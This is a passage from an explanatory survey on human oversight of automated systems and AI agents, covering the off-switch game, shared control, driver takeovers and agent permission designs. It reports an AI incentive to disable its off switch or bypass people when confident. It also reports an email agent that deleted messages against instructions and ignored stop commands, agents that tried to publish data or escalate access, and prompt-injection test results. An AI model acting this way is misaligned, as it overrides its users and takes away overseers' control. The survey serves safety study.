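This is still worse than having no AI. In this example, an AI with authority would need to find the ideal choice about 89% of the time before the company gained anything from it.

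Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its workers alert. It may also prefer a biased AI whose choices the workers dislike, so that they try harder to make the decisions themselves. Both conclusions depend on how much the AI changes people's effort. If the driver in the example worked just as hard whatever the AI did, an AI that filled in when the driver didn't know what to do could only help.

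In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when an AI showed them a confident prediction. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and have people decide the rest with its predictions in view. But showing people the predictions added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing up the cases.

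This policy resembles Horvitz's method, since the system acts above some level of confidence and turns to a person below it. It suits fact-checking, where a mistake on one claim does about as much harm as a mistake on another. It is riskier for actions where some mistakes do far more harm than others, because even when a system is 99% sure of a command, a 1% chance of error can be too high.

### The off-switch game

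A cap or a veto is useless if the system can get around it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that maximises some goal would leave its own off switch working. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has turned it off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, gives the example of a machine that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

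In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, so the two disagree only when the robot is wrong about what the human wants.

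If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The robot gets to carry out the good actions, and the human stops the bad ones. The gain from waiting is:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is what the robot can expect if the human chooses after seeing the true value, and the second is the best it can expect if it relies on its own estimate.

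This is the earlier choice between acting, asking and doing nothing, with the same numbers, except that asking carries no penalty. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of being worth −9. Acting is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.95, so the gain from waiting is 0.45. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 1, the gain falls to 0.09, and if it is completely sure, the gain is zero.

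Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot whose estimate of an action's value to the human follows a bell curve. If the action is worth 1 on average, the gain from waiting is about 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, about 0.08 when it is 1, and about 0.40 when it is 2. The more uncertain the robot is about what the human wants, the more it gains by leaving the switch alone.

The robot gains from waiting for the human because the human knows something about whether the action is good. If lightning were equally likely to strike the robot whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing by waiting for it. A robot that treated the human's response as equally random would have no reason to wait for that either.

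### How user error weakens the reason to obey

A human who makes mistakes is less useful to the robot, but the effect depends on the type of mistake. An inattentive user who allows every good action and stops 13.6% of bad ones still gives the robot a small reason to wait for the user's decision, because waiting prevents some bad actions and no good ones. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, waiting is worth about 0.56 and acting 0.50.

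Users who refuse good actions are a bigger problem for obedience. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one is worth −9, and the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten in either case. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good should still wait for the human's decision, because waiting is worth 0.81 on average and acting is worth 0.50. At 99%, waiting is worth 0.882 and acting is worth 0.90, so the robot does better by bypassing the human. The same is true whenever it is more than about 98.8% sure.

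Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act, and the difference is:

gain = E[U π(U)] − μ

For a bell curve, E[*U* π(*U*)] equals μE[π] + σ²E[π′], where π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the action's value. Substituting this gives:

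gain = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π])

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human is good at telling better actions from worse ones. The second is the expected loss if the human switched the robot off just as often but at random. If the human decides by tossing a coin, π′ is zero and the human refuses half of all actions, so for an action worth 1 on average, the gain from waiting is −0.5.

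One example in the paper is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to know when stopping would help. But an adult passenger who sees a fault that the car's sensors have missed has good reason to stop the car.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that the robot be as uncertain about what the human wants as the evidence justifies. They show that making it extremely uncertain as a precaution, so that it always waits, makes it less useful because it ignores good evidence. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, since it also has to pick which one to propose.

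### What the off-switch game assumes

In the game, the human knows what the action is worth, but real users often don't. For example, a coding agent may ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py" without showing what the file contains. The answer would be of little use to a robot if the user could not judge the command. Explaining the command's effects first could make the answer more useful, but the game doesn't include that option.

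In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. They analyse a single decision, whereas people and machines that work together for longer adapt to each other.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later described the game in more standard terms, as a game of incomplete information, in which one player is unsure of the rules. It removes that uncertainty with a method from the economist John Harsanyi. An imaginary player called Nature first chooses the value of the action at random, using probabilities that both players know.

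The most doubtful assumption for current AI is that the system is trying to do what the user wants and accurately tracks how unsure it is. Herrmann and colleagues note that neural-network AI systems may have preferences that are inconsistent or change with context. Nobody can simply set the variance of a language model's beliefs about its user's goals, the way one can for the system in the game.

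Even a system that is trying to help has little reason to ask permission if it is wrongly confident that the user would say yes. Claude Code's automated check was sometimes confidently wrong about what users had agreed to. Designers therefore can't rely on a system's uncertainty alone to keep it under control. They also need an off switch that the system can't disable, however sure it is that the user would want it to continue.

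## Sharing the controls and taking them back

Shared control, in which the user and the system act on the same controls at once, lets the user make small corrections to a machine, whereas an off switch can only stop it. It suits tasks such as steering a car or guiding a robot arm, where a person gives commands continuously and could hardly approve each one. Other designs leave the machine to work alone and rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits. That works only if the person is ready, and people are often least ready when the machine has been doing well.

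### Blending two commands

Someone who guides a robot arm from a distance may know exactly which object they want but be unable to move the hand precisely enough to grasp it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe a robot that predicts the goal from the user's movements, works out its own way of getting there, and averages the two commands:

command = (1 − α) × user + α × machine

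The number α is the machine's share of control. If it is 0, the user has full control, and if it is 1, the machine does.

Suppose the user is reaching for a cup on the right and moves the hand towards it at 10 cm per second. The machine has correctly predicted the cup and would slow the hand to 6 cm per second for the grasp. If the user and the machine have equal shares of control, the hand moves right at 8 cm per second. If the machine has instead wrongly predicted a bottle on the left and commands 10 cm per second to the left, equal shares make the hand stop.

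| Machine's share (α) | Result when the machine predicts the cup | Result when it predicts the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Right at 8.8 cm/s | Right at 4 cm/s |
| 0.5 | Right at 8 cm/s | No movement |
| 0.7 | Right at 7.2 cm/s | Left at 4 cm/s |

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a user can always escape a standstill by changing their command, unless the machine directly opposes every possible command with exactly the share needed to cancel it. But the hand may still move the wrong way. If the machine has a share of 0.7 and keeps commanding 10 cm per second to the left, the user has to command more than 23 cm per second to the right before the hand moves right. If the joystick only goes up to 20 cm per second, the user can't move the hand right, much as the pilots at Nagoya ran out of elevator.

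### How large the machine's share should be

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that the machine's share should depend on how confident it is in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted object, and D is the distance beyond which the confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, the confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. A "timid" robot increases its share of control as its confidence grows but never takes over completely. An "aggressive" robot takes charge as soon as its confidence passes a threshold.

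Dragan and Srinivasa tested both kinds of help on eight students, who made a robot arm grasp an object by moving their own arms. The robot predicted the wrong object in half the tasks, and half the tasks were hard because the object was barely within reach. Tasks took 19.4 seconds longer on average with aggressive help. But when the task was hard and the prediction was right, all eight students were faster with it. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. These figures imply that it saved roughly 9 seconds when the robot was right and added roughly 48 when the robot was wrong.

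The students mostly preferred whichever kind of help was faster. When the task was easy and the robot's predictions were correct, they disagreed. Some chose timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising they were no longer in control. Task difficulty may also explain why people with spinal cord injuries, in the study by Kim and colleagues, were happier operating a robotic arm manually. Their grasping tasks took about as long under manual control as in the autonomous mode, so automation was of little benefit to them. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the machine's share of control should also depend on its confidence in the user, and even on who the user is.

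A robot that bases its confidence on distance becomes more confident as it carries the hand towards an object, even if it is the wrong one. The students usually noticed and pushed the other way, which lowered the robot's confidence again. Later designs build in more protection. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the machine's share at 0.8, so the user always has some influence. In the cup example, however, a machine with a share of 0.8 would still drag the hand left at 6 cm per second.

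A user may also want something that isn't on the machine's list of goals. A robot whose only listed goals are the cup and the bottle will then help with whichever seems more likely, even if the user wants neither. The method in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) gives the user more authority when no known goal explains their movements. *BlenDAgger* (2026) shifts control towards the person when their commands diverge from the machine's, when the machine's confidence is low, or when the person pushes hard. The shift is gradual so that the person has time to react. By contrast, MCAS kept trimming however hard the pilots pulled.

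Even a well-chosen share of control can't resolve every conflict, because averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the machine steers right, giving them equal control sends the wheelchair straight into it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the general point that blending a safe human command with a safe machine command can produce an unsafe one. Blending therefore works best for refining movements towards a shared goal. When the goals differ, it is usually better to follow one command or the other.

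### Force feedback on a steering wheel

When a system blends a user's commands with its own, the user may not be able to tell how much of the resulting movement is theirs. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, recommend letting people feel the machine's contribution. In a car, for example, the driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, and the wheel's position alone determines where the car goes. The driver can give way to the motor, resist it or ignore it.

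The motor usually acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the system has calculated:

torque = K × (system's angle − actual angle)

The stiffness, K, determines how much authority the system has. Suppose the driver holds the wheel 10° away from the system's angle. If K is 0.2 newton metres per degree, the driver has to resist 2 newton metres, which is like a 1 kg weight hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. If K is 1, the weight is more like 5 kg. At zero stiffness the driver steers alone, and at a very high stiffness the system does. As long as the motor is weaker than the driver, the driver can override the system.

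In a simulator experiment, 42 people drove round bends with and without this kind of guidance. With it, they reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller. When the system steered alone, the largest deviation was 35% smaller than with manual driving. The steering was therefore more accurate without the drivers' involvement, and the case for sharing control depends on what happens when the system is wrong.

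A lane-keeping system is wrong whenever the driver has a good reason to leave the lane. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which guidance improved lane-following by at least 30%. But when obstacles were in the lane, drivers with guidance put in more effort and hit more of them than drivers without it. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulated conflict between driver and system using a model of a driver. The car strayed by at most 0.25 m when the two agreed, but by 0.64 m when a tense driver fought the system. A relaxed driver with no assistance strayed by 0.35 m.

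The system could switch off when the driver signals a lane change, but drivers sometimes forget to signal. Abbink and his colleagues at Delft built one that changes its target lane if the driver pushes the wheel firmly enough. Drivers felt as if they were pushing the car over a small hill, and signalling reduced the force they needed. For an obstacle straight ahead, the team reduced the wheel's stiffness, or reversed it so that the wheel resisted going straight on. The driver chose which side to pass, and the system then helped steer. In a simulator, this reduced crashes and made drivers respond at least a tenth of a second sooner.

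Better tuning can prevent many smaller disagreements, such as those with drivers who like to cut corners. In the simulator study *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, stronger support in anticipating bends reduced the conflict between driver and motor by 70% and the driver's effort by 81%. Drivers also accepted it more readily.

Drivers of ordinary cars can turn off a lane system that annoys them. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* reports that only 51% of 983 vehicles inspected at dealerships in 2016 had the system switched on. Drivers were more likely to leave it on if it braked, steered or vibrated. Eight years later, 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles had it on, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, says carmakers have largely solved the problem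 of irritating alerts.

Drivers may also come to depend on guidance they like. Guidance makes steering smoother and more accurate, but in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, de Winter and Dodou question whether smoothness and accuracy are what matter for safety. They worry that drivers who always have help won't learn how the car responds to the wheel. In another simulator experiment, 32 people drove with several kinds of guidance, which shut down without warning just before a bend. With strong continuous guidance, the furthest they strayed in a similar bend before the shutdown averaged 0.27 m, compared with 0.44 m for unassisted driving. After the shutdown, it averaged 0.68 m, compared with 0.46 m for unassisted driving, though they recovered quickly. Guidance that acted only when the car was heading more than half a metre off centre had no such aftereffect and prevented large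 errors just as well, but drivers found the basic version less satisfying.

### When people and machines adapt to each other

The steering systems described so far follow fixed rules while the driver gets used to them. Other machines keep learning from their users while their users learn from them. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) ran three online experiments with 20 people each to investigate which side benefits.

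Each person moved a cursor left or right to keep a rectangle on the screen as small as possible. The rectangle's height showed the person's score, which depended on the cursor's position, *h*, and on a number, *m*, that the machine chose and didn't show. The machine had a different score to minimise. The person's score was lowest at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, while the machine's was lowest when both were zero.

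In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its number at various speeds to get a better result for itself. When it held the number fixed, the two sides settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own choice. When it adjusted very fast, it in effect copied the cursor's position. This made it predictable, and people found a position that exploited the copying. In the second experiment, the machine also estimated how people would react to changes in its number and used that estimate to choose its best response. The outcome became even better for the person and worse for the machine.

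The third machine tried pairs of slightly different rules for responding to the cursor, and kept changing its rule in whichever direction lowered its own penalty. In theory, it ends up with *m* = (5/11)*h*. Under that rule, the person's best position is zero, which is also the machine's ideal. People still responded sensibly to what they saw on the screen, but the machine had changed which response was best for them.

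The formulas in the paper give these costs for the predicted outcomes, which people's actual play came close to:

| What the machine does | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its number fixed | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Responds almost instantly to the cursor | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Also estimates how the person will react | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Learns a rule that steers the person | 0.096 | 0 |

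Mutual adaptation therefore favoured the person in two experiments and the machine in the third. The steering rule raised the person's cost by 20% compared with a machine that simply responded quickly, although the person still did better than with a fixed number. A person who had played only against the third machine could not have known that a better result was possible. A company that tests versions of a feed on its users and keeps the most profitable one does something broadly similar. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may need limits when their goals conflict with people's.

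The same kind of learning can also serve the user. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the machine's only goal was to minimise the same quantity as the person, which it could not observe. It learned by varying its own behaviour and tracking how the person responded. Across four versions of the game, with 140 people in total, its estimates converged on the person's best outcome within ten rounds. A powered leg brace might use this method to learn what makes walking easiest without measuring the wearer's energy use. But the researchers told participants what to minimise, and people's own goals may be less clear or less stable.

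### What automation leaves for people to do

Many systems do the whole job while a person watches and takes over if something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a poor division of labour. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

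People are bad at watching for rare faults, as the experiments on vigilance and rare targets show. They also lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has only monitored a process for years may be a beginner at running it. Yet operators usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing, and an emergency leaves too little time to find out. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this.

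She also pointed out that the first generation of operators had learned their skills by running plants manually, experience their successors would not have. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Bainbridge worked mostly from industrial examples and reasoning. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that as automation increased, people performed better and had less work while everything functioned, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. By that measure, it is safer to rely on a warning that the car is drifting than on a system that decides how to correct the drift.

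Jamieson and Skraaning challenged this in 2020. They looked for the trade-off among trained operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators and did not find it. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex workplaces, where operators have colleagues, procedures and years of training. Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and others who worked on the 2014 analysis replied that the study had not properly tested the effect.

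Participants in laboratory studies often have little time to learn an artificial task, so they may depend on the automation more than professionals would. But few professionals are available for experiments, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. The crews in the aircraft and ship accidents were trained professionals, and several still struggled to take over. Accidents can't show how common such failures are, though, because crews who take over smoothly rarely make the news. The trade-off seems well established for people with little training, including most car drivers, but uncertain for expert teams.

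### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Across the meta-analysis, people and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The people judging hotel reviews could not, and they overruled the AI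 too often when it was right. The 42 drivers in the simulator also made the steering system less accurate than it was on its own.

Results were better for tasks where people created something, such as text, than for tasks where they made a decision, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so it probably now outperforms people at many more tasks, and adding a person's judgement to every decision is more likely to lower the average score.

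A person who slightly lowers average accuracy over a thousand routine decisions may still be worth keeping involved if they prevent one disaster. The meta-analysis doesn't measure that benefit, but it does suggest that designers should test the person and machine together against the machine alone, instead of assuming that a human check helps.

### Why supervising drivers respond late

Most automated driving features on sale are Level 2, so drivers have to supervise them. This is the job Bainbridge described, and drivers usually get no special training for it.

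Drivers' attention declines as they gain experience with partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of people who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

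Even drivers who are watching the road can fail to take over in time. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them that the system might not handle every obstacle. After about half an hour, a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit it even though they were looking at it. They had apparently come to expect the car to deal with the obstacle, and realised too late that it wouldn't.

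A supervisor who isn't looking has even less chance of stepping in in time. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system failed to predict her path. The NTSB found that the operator, who had been glancing at her phone, looked back at the road about one second before the crash.

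Sharing control may help keep drivers involved. Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off and have to be restarted. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose systems stay on were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, possibly because people hesitate to intervene if they will then have to turn the system back on. But the owners were predicting their own behavior, and people who buy different makes of car may differ in other ways.

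Level 2 features have not clearly made driving safer overall. IIHS has found little evidence that they prevent crashes. Cars with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist appeared to crash less, but the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where the feature offers little convenience. Better headlights on the more expensive versions, or differences between the drivers, may explain the lower crash rate.

### How long a takeover takes

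At Level 3, the driver can look away from the road but must take over when the car alerts them. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to do this, most of them in simulators, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and responded faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

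Designers have to plan for slow responses, which an average doesn't show. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over at 70 mph in a simulator, with no emergency and no time limit. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 60 to 800 metres.

A driver can respond quickly but still respond badly. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers who had five seconds before reaching an obstacle reacted sooner than those who had seven, but generally handled the situation worse. Most takeover times measure when a driver touches the controls, which can be long before the driver knows what is in the next lane.

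With force feedback, the system can hand over control gradually, reducing the stiffness of the wheel while the driver begins to steer. In a simulator experiment with 30 drivers, this led to steadier steering than an abrupt switch. A gradual handover doesn't help a driver who is asleep, so the car also needs a way to cope if nobody responds. UN rules for automated lane keeping generally require the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it requests a takeover, and then to come to a stop if the driver still hasn't responded.

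### Hands-off and eyes-off driving

Carmakers have found it much easier to sell hands-off driving than eyes-off driving. Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, while a camera checks that they are watching the road. These are still Level 2 systems. The camera can detect a driver who looks away, but not one who looks straight at an obstacle and expects the car to avoid it, as Victor's participants did.

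Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. It first worked at up to 60 km/h, and from 2025 at up to 95 km/h on motorways. In the United States, it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. In January 2026, the company left it out of the updated S-Class after weak demand and high costs. China approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, for certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing, at up to 50 and 80 km/h. General Motors and Ford have both announced eyes-off systems for 2028.

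The low speeds make takeovers safer, because a car in a traffic jam can stop if its driver doesn't respond. They also limit what buyers get for their money. A system that worked at full motorway speed would be more useful, but it would have to handle almost everything that might happen before a distracted driver was ready to take over, which would make it close to Level 4.

Robotaxi companies have largely avoided the problem by not relying on a driver. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, for example because roadworks block its lane, the car can request advice from a remote worker. The worker might suggest a route around the obstruction, but the car still does the driving. Because the car can usually wait for an answer, nobody has to understand the scene and take the wheel within seconds.

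## Setting the level of control over AI agents

An AI agent can usually wait for a person's answer, but only if something makes it wait. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway and did not stop when she told it to from her phone. She had to run to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

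The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room for the text it was working with. When it condensed its record of the session, a step called compaction, it lost her instruction. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks what hope other people have if a specialist struggles with these agents.

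Yue's expertise mattered less than the lack of an enforced limit. If she had given the agent permission to read and label her emails but not to delete them, it could not have deleted any, even if it forgot all her instructions. The agent later apologised and saved a rule to get explicit approval in future, but that rule also works only if the agent remembers and follows it.

Requiring Yue's approval for every action would also have saved her emails, as long as she read the prompts. People often don't read them, so designers have tried asking users to decide something different or to decide at a different time.

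### Rules that users write in advance

A user can make some decisions before the agent starts by setting rules that software enforces. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions while helping with email and a trip. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those requests, such as buying $12 travel insurance, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

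One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged beforehand. A third group first wrote four rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to do it.

| | Approve each action | AI screening with prompts | Users' own rules |
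|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |

The rules did badly mainly because users set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 at the time, and rules had automatically allowed the other 15.

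Choosing "ask" was reasonable when one rule had to cover very different cases. A rule against all deletion would have prevented the loss of the timesheet, but also the removal of a duplicate itinerary. Both actions involving private information were unwanted, though, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything people wanted. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", presumably because they didn't know what the assistant would try.

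People who had written rules approved more when asked, which is harder to explain. They let the assistant read their bank transactions 65% of the time, compared with 35% in the group that approved each action. People who had chosen "never" did not see these prompts, so those who saw them may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain why the rule-writing group as a whole blocked less, because automatic refusals count as blocks. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't show whether this is true, and all three groups felt similarly in control.

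The study was small, and its groups were not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited more people for the rules group only, to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 people recruited before that, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less than the group that approved each action, but it had only 16 members. In the full sample, the difference between rules and AI screening was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also judged which actions were "unwanted" based on what the task required. Of the 109 people asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm their flight, 98 said yes, and many of them may have wanted the call.

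Software developers tend to write rules that are too loose. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules were as broad as the one that let Codex run any Python command. Narrower rules would help both groups. Yan suggests that the system could propose them based on what a user has approved. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to a colleague could allow all messages to that colleague and still see a prompt about anyone new.

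### Why these users did better than the coding testers

Anthropic's coding testers blocked a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The people who approved each action in Yan's study blocked unwanted actions over four times as often. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to read, so they had less time to get tired. But fatigue can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early in their sessions.

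The wording probably matters more. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", but even a developer may learn very little from a shell command. Unwanted actions were also common in Yan's study, at seven out of 18, whereas each tester saw a single planted command among many ordinary ones. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", while the testers had programming to do and the prompts interrupted it.

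The two studies also measured different mistakes, buying unrequested insurance in one and running a destructive command in the other, so the higher figure doesn't show that people outside the software industry are better at supervising agents. An office worker whose agent makes one bad request a month would still benefit from plain wording, but might become as inattentive as the testers.

### Letting an AI model screen the actions

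The AI model in Yan's study flagged all seven unwanted actions, but it could only pass them to the users, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the users needed, including a ride to the airport. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much losing those three actions would matter to the users.

Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions itself, which helps explain why it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or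 run the command personally.

Anthropic describes an agent at its own offices that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A tired person could easily have approved either step, because both would have helped finish the task.

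With this arrangement, the user decides what to ask for and can add rules, but a model judges each action. An attacker may try to influence that judgement through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. Anthropic commissioned a test with 720 such attacks on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded when Codex's automated reviewer was on and 19.0% when Codex ran with full access.

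OpenAI's reviewer therefore seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Auto mode had much less to prevent, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with it off. The comparison between companies is weaker evidence, because the testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### Checking partway through a task

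Another option is to let the agent complete several steps before the user checks them together. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents to plan trips, fill in spreadsheets and edit pictures. The agents mostly ran to the end before anyone checked their work, and seven of the eight disliked this. When the result was wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

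Zhou and colleagues use this pattern to calculate when a check saves time. In a simplified version, the user checks after every *n* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of being right. The expected extra time for each group of *n* steps is:

extra time = c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)[dm + r(n − m + 1)]

Here c is the time for one check, d is the time to inspect a step when looking for the mistake, and r is the time to redo a step. The sum covers every position *m*, from 1 to *n*, where the first mistake could be. Suppose that a task has ten steps, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. If the agent gets the redone steps right, the expected extra time for the whole task is:

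| When the user checks | Agent gets 90% of steps right | Agent gets 99% of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 125 seconds | 103 seconds |
| After every second step | 86 seconds | 54 seconds |
| After every fifth step | 84 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Only at the end | 108 seconds | 23 seconds |

Checking halfway through and again at the end works best with the less accurate agent. With the more accurate one, the user saves time by checking only at the end. Checking every step is slowest with either agent.

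Zhou and colleagues tested their full model on 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Checkpoints at the calculated times reduced the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, about 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them to a single check at the end. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent made a mistake early, but made the task 4.5% slower when the mistake came late, because users had spent time confirming correct steps.

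The model measures only time, so an email to the wrong person counts as something the agent can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding required checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Nearly every trial in their experiment contained a mistake, which gave people a reason to look carefully. Someone who finds nothing wrong at 50 checkpoints in a row may start approving them as automatically as they would approve single commands.

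### Approving consequences instead of commands

A user can check an agent's action at the right moment and still miss a problem if the permission request doesn't show it. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. The user can't tell that sending the file would break the instruction without knowing what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

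*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to design a prompt that states the consequence. The prompt repeats the user's original restriction and says that the attachment contains rows from the invoices and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The user then decides whether this breaks the restriction. The information comes from software that records the agent's actions, not from the agent's own description of them.

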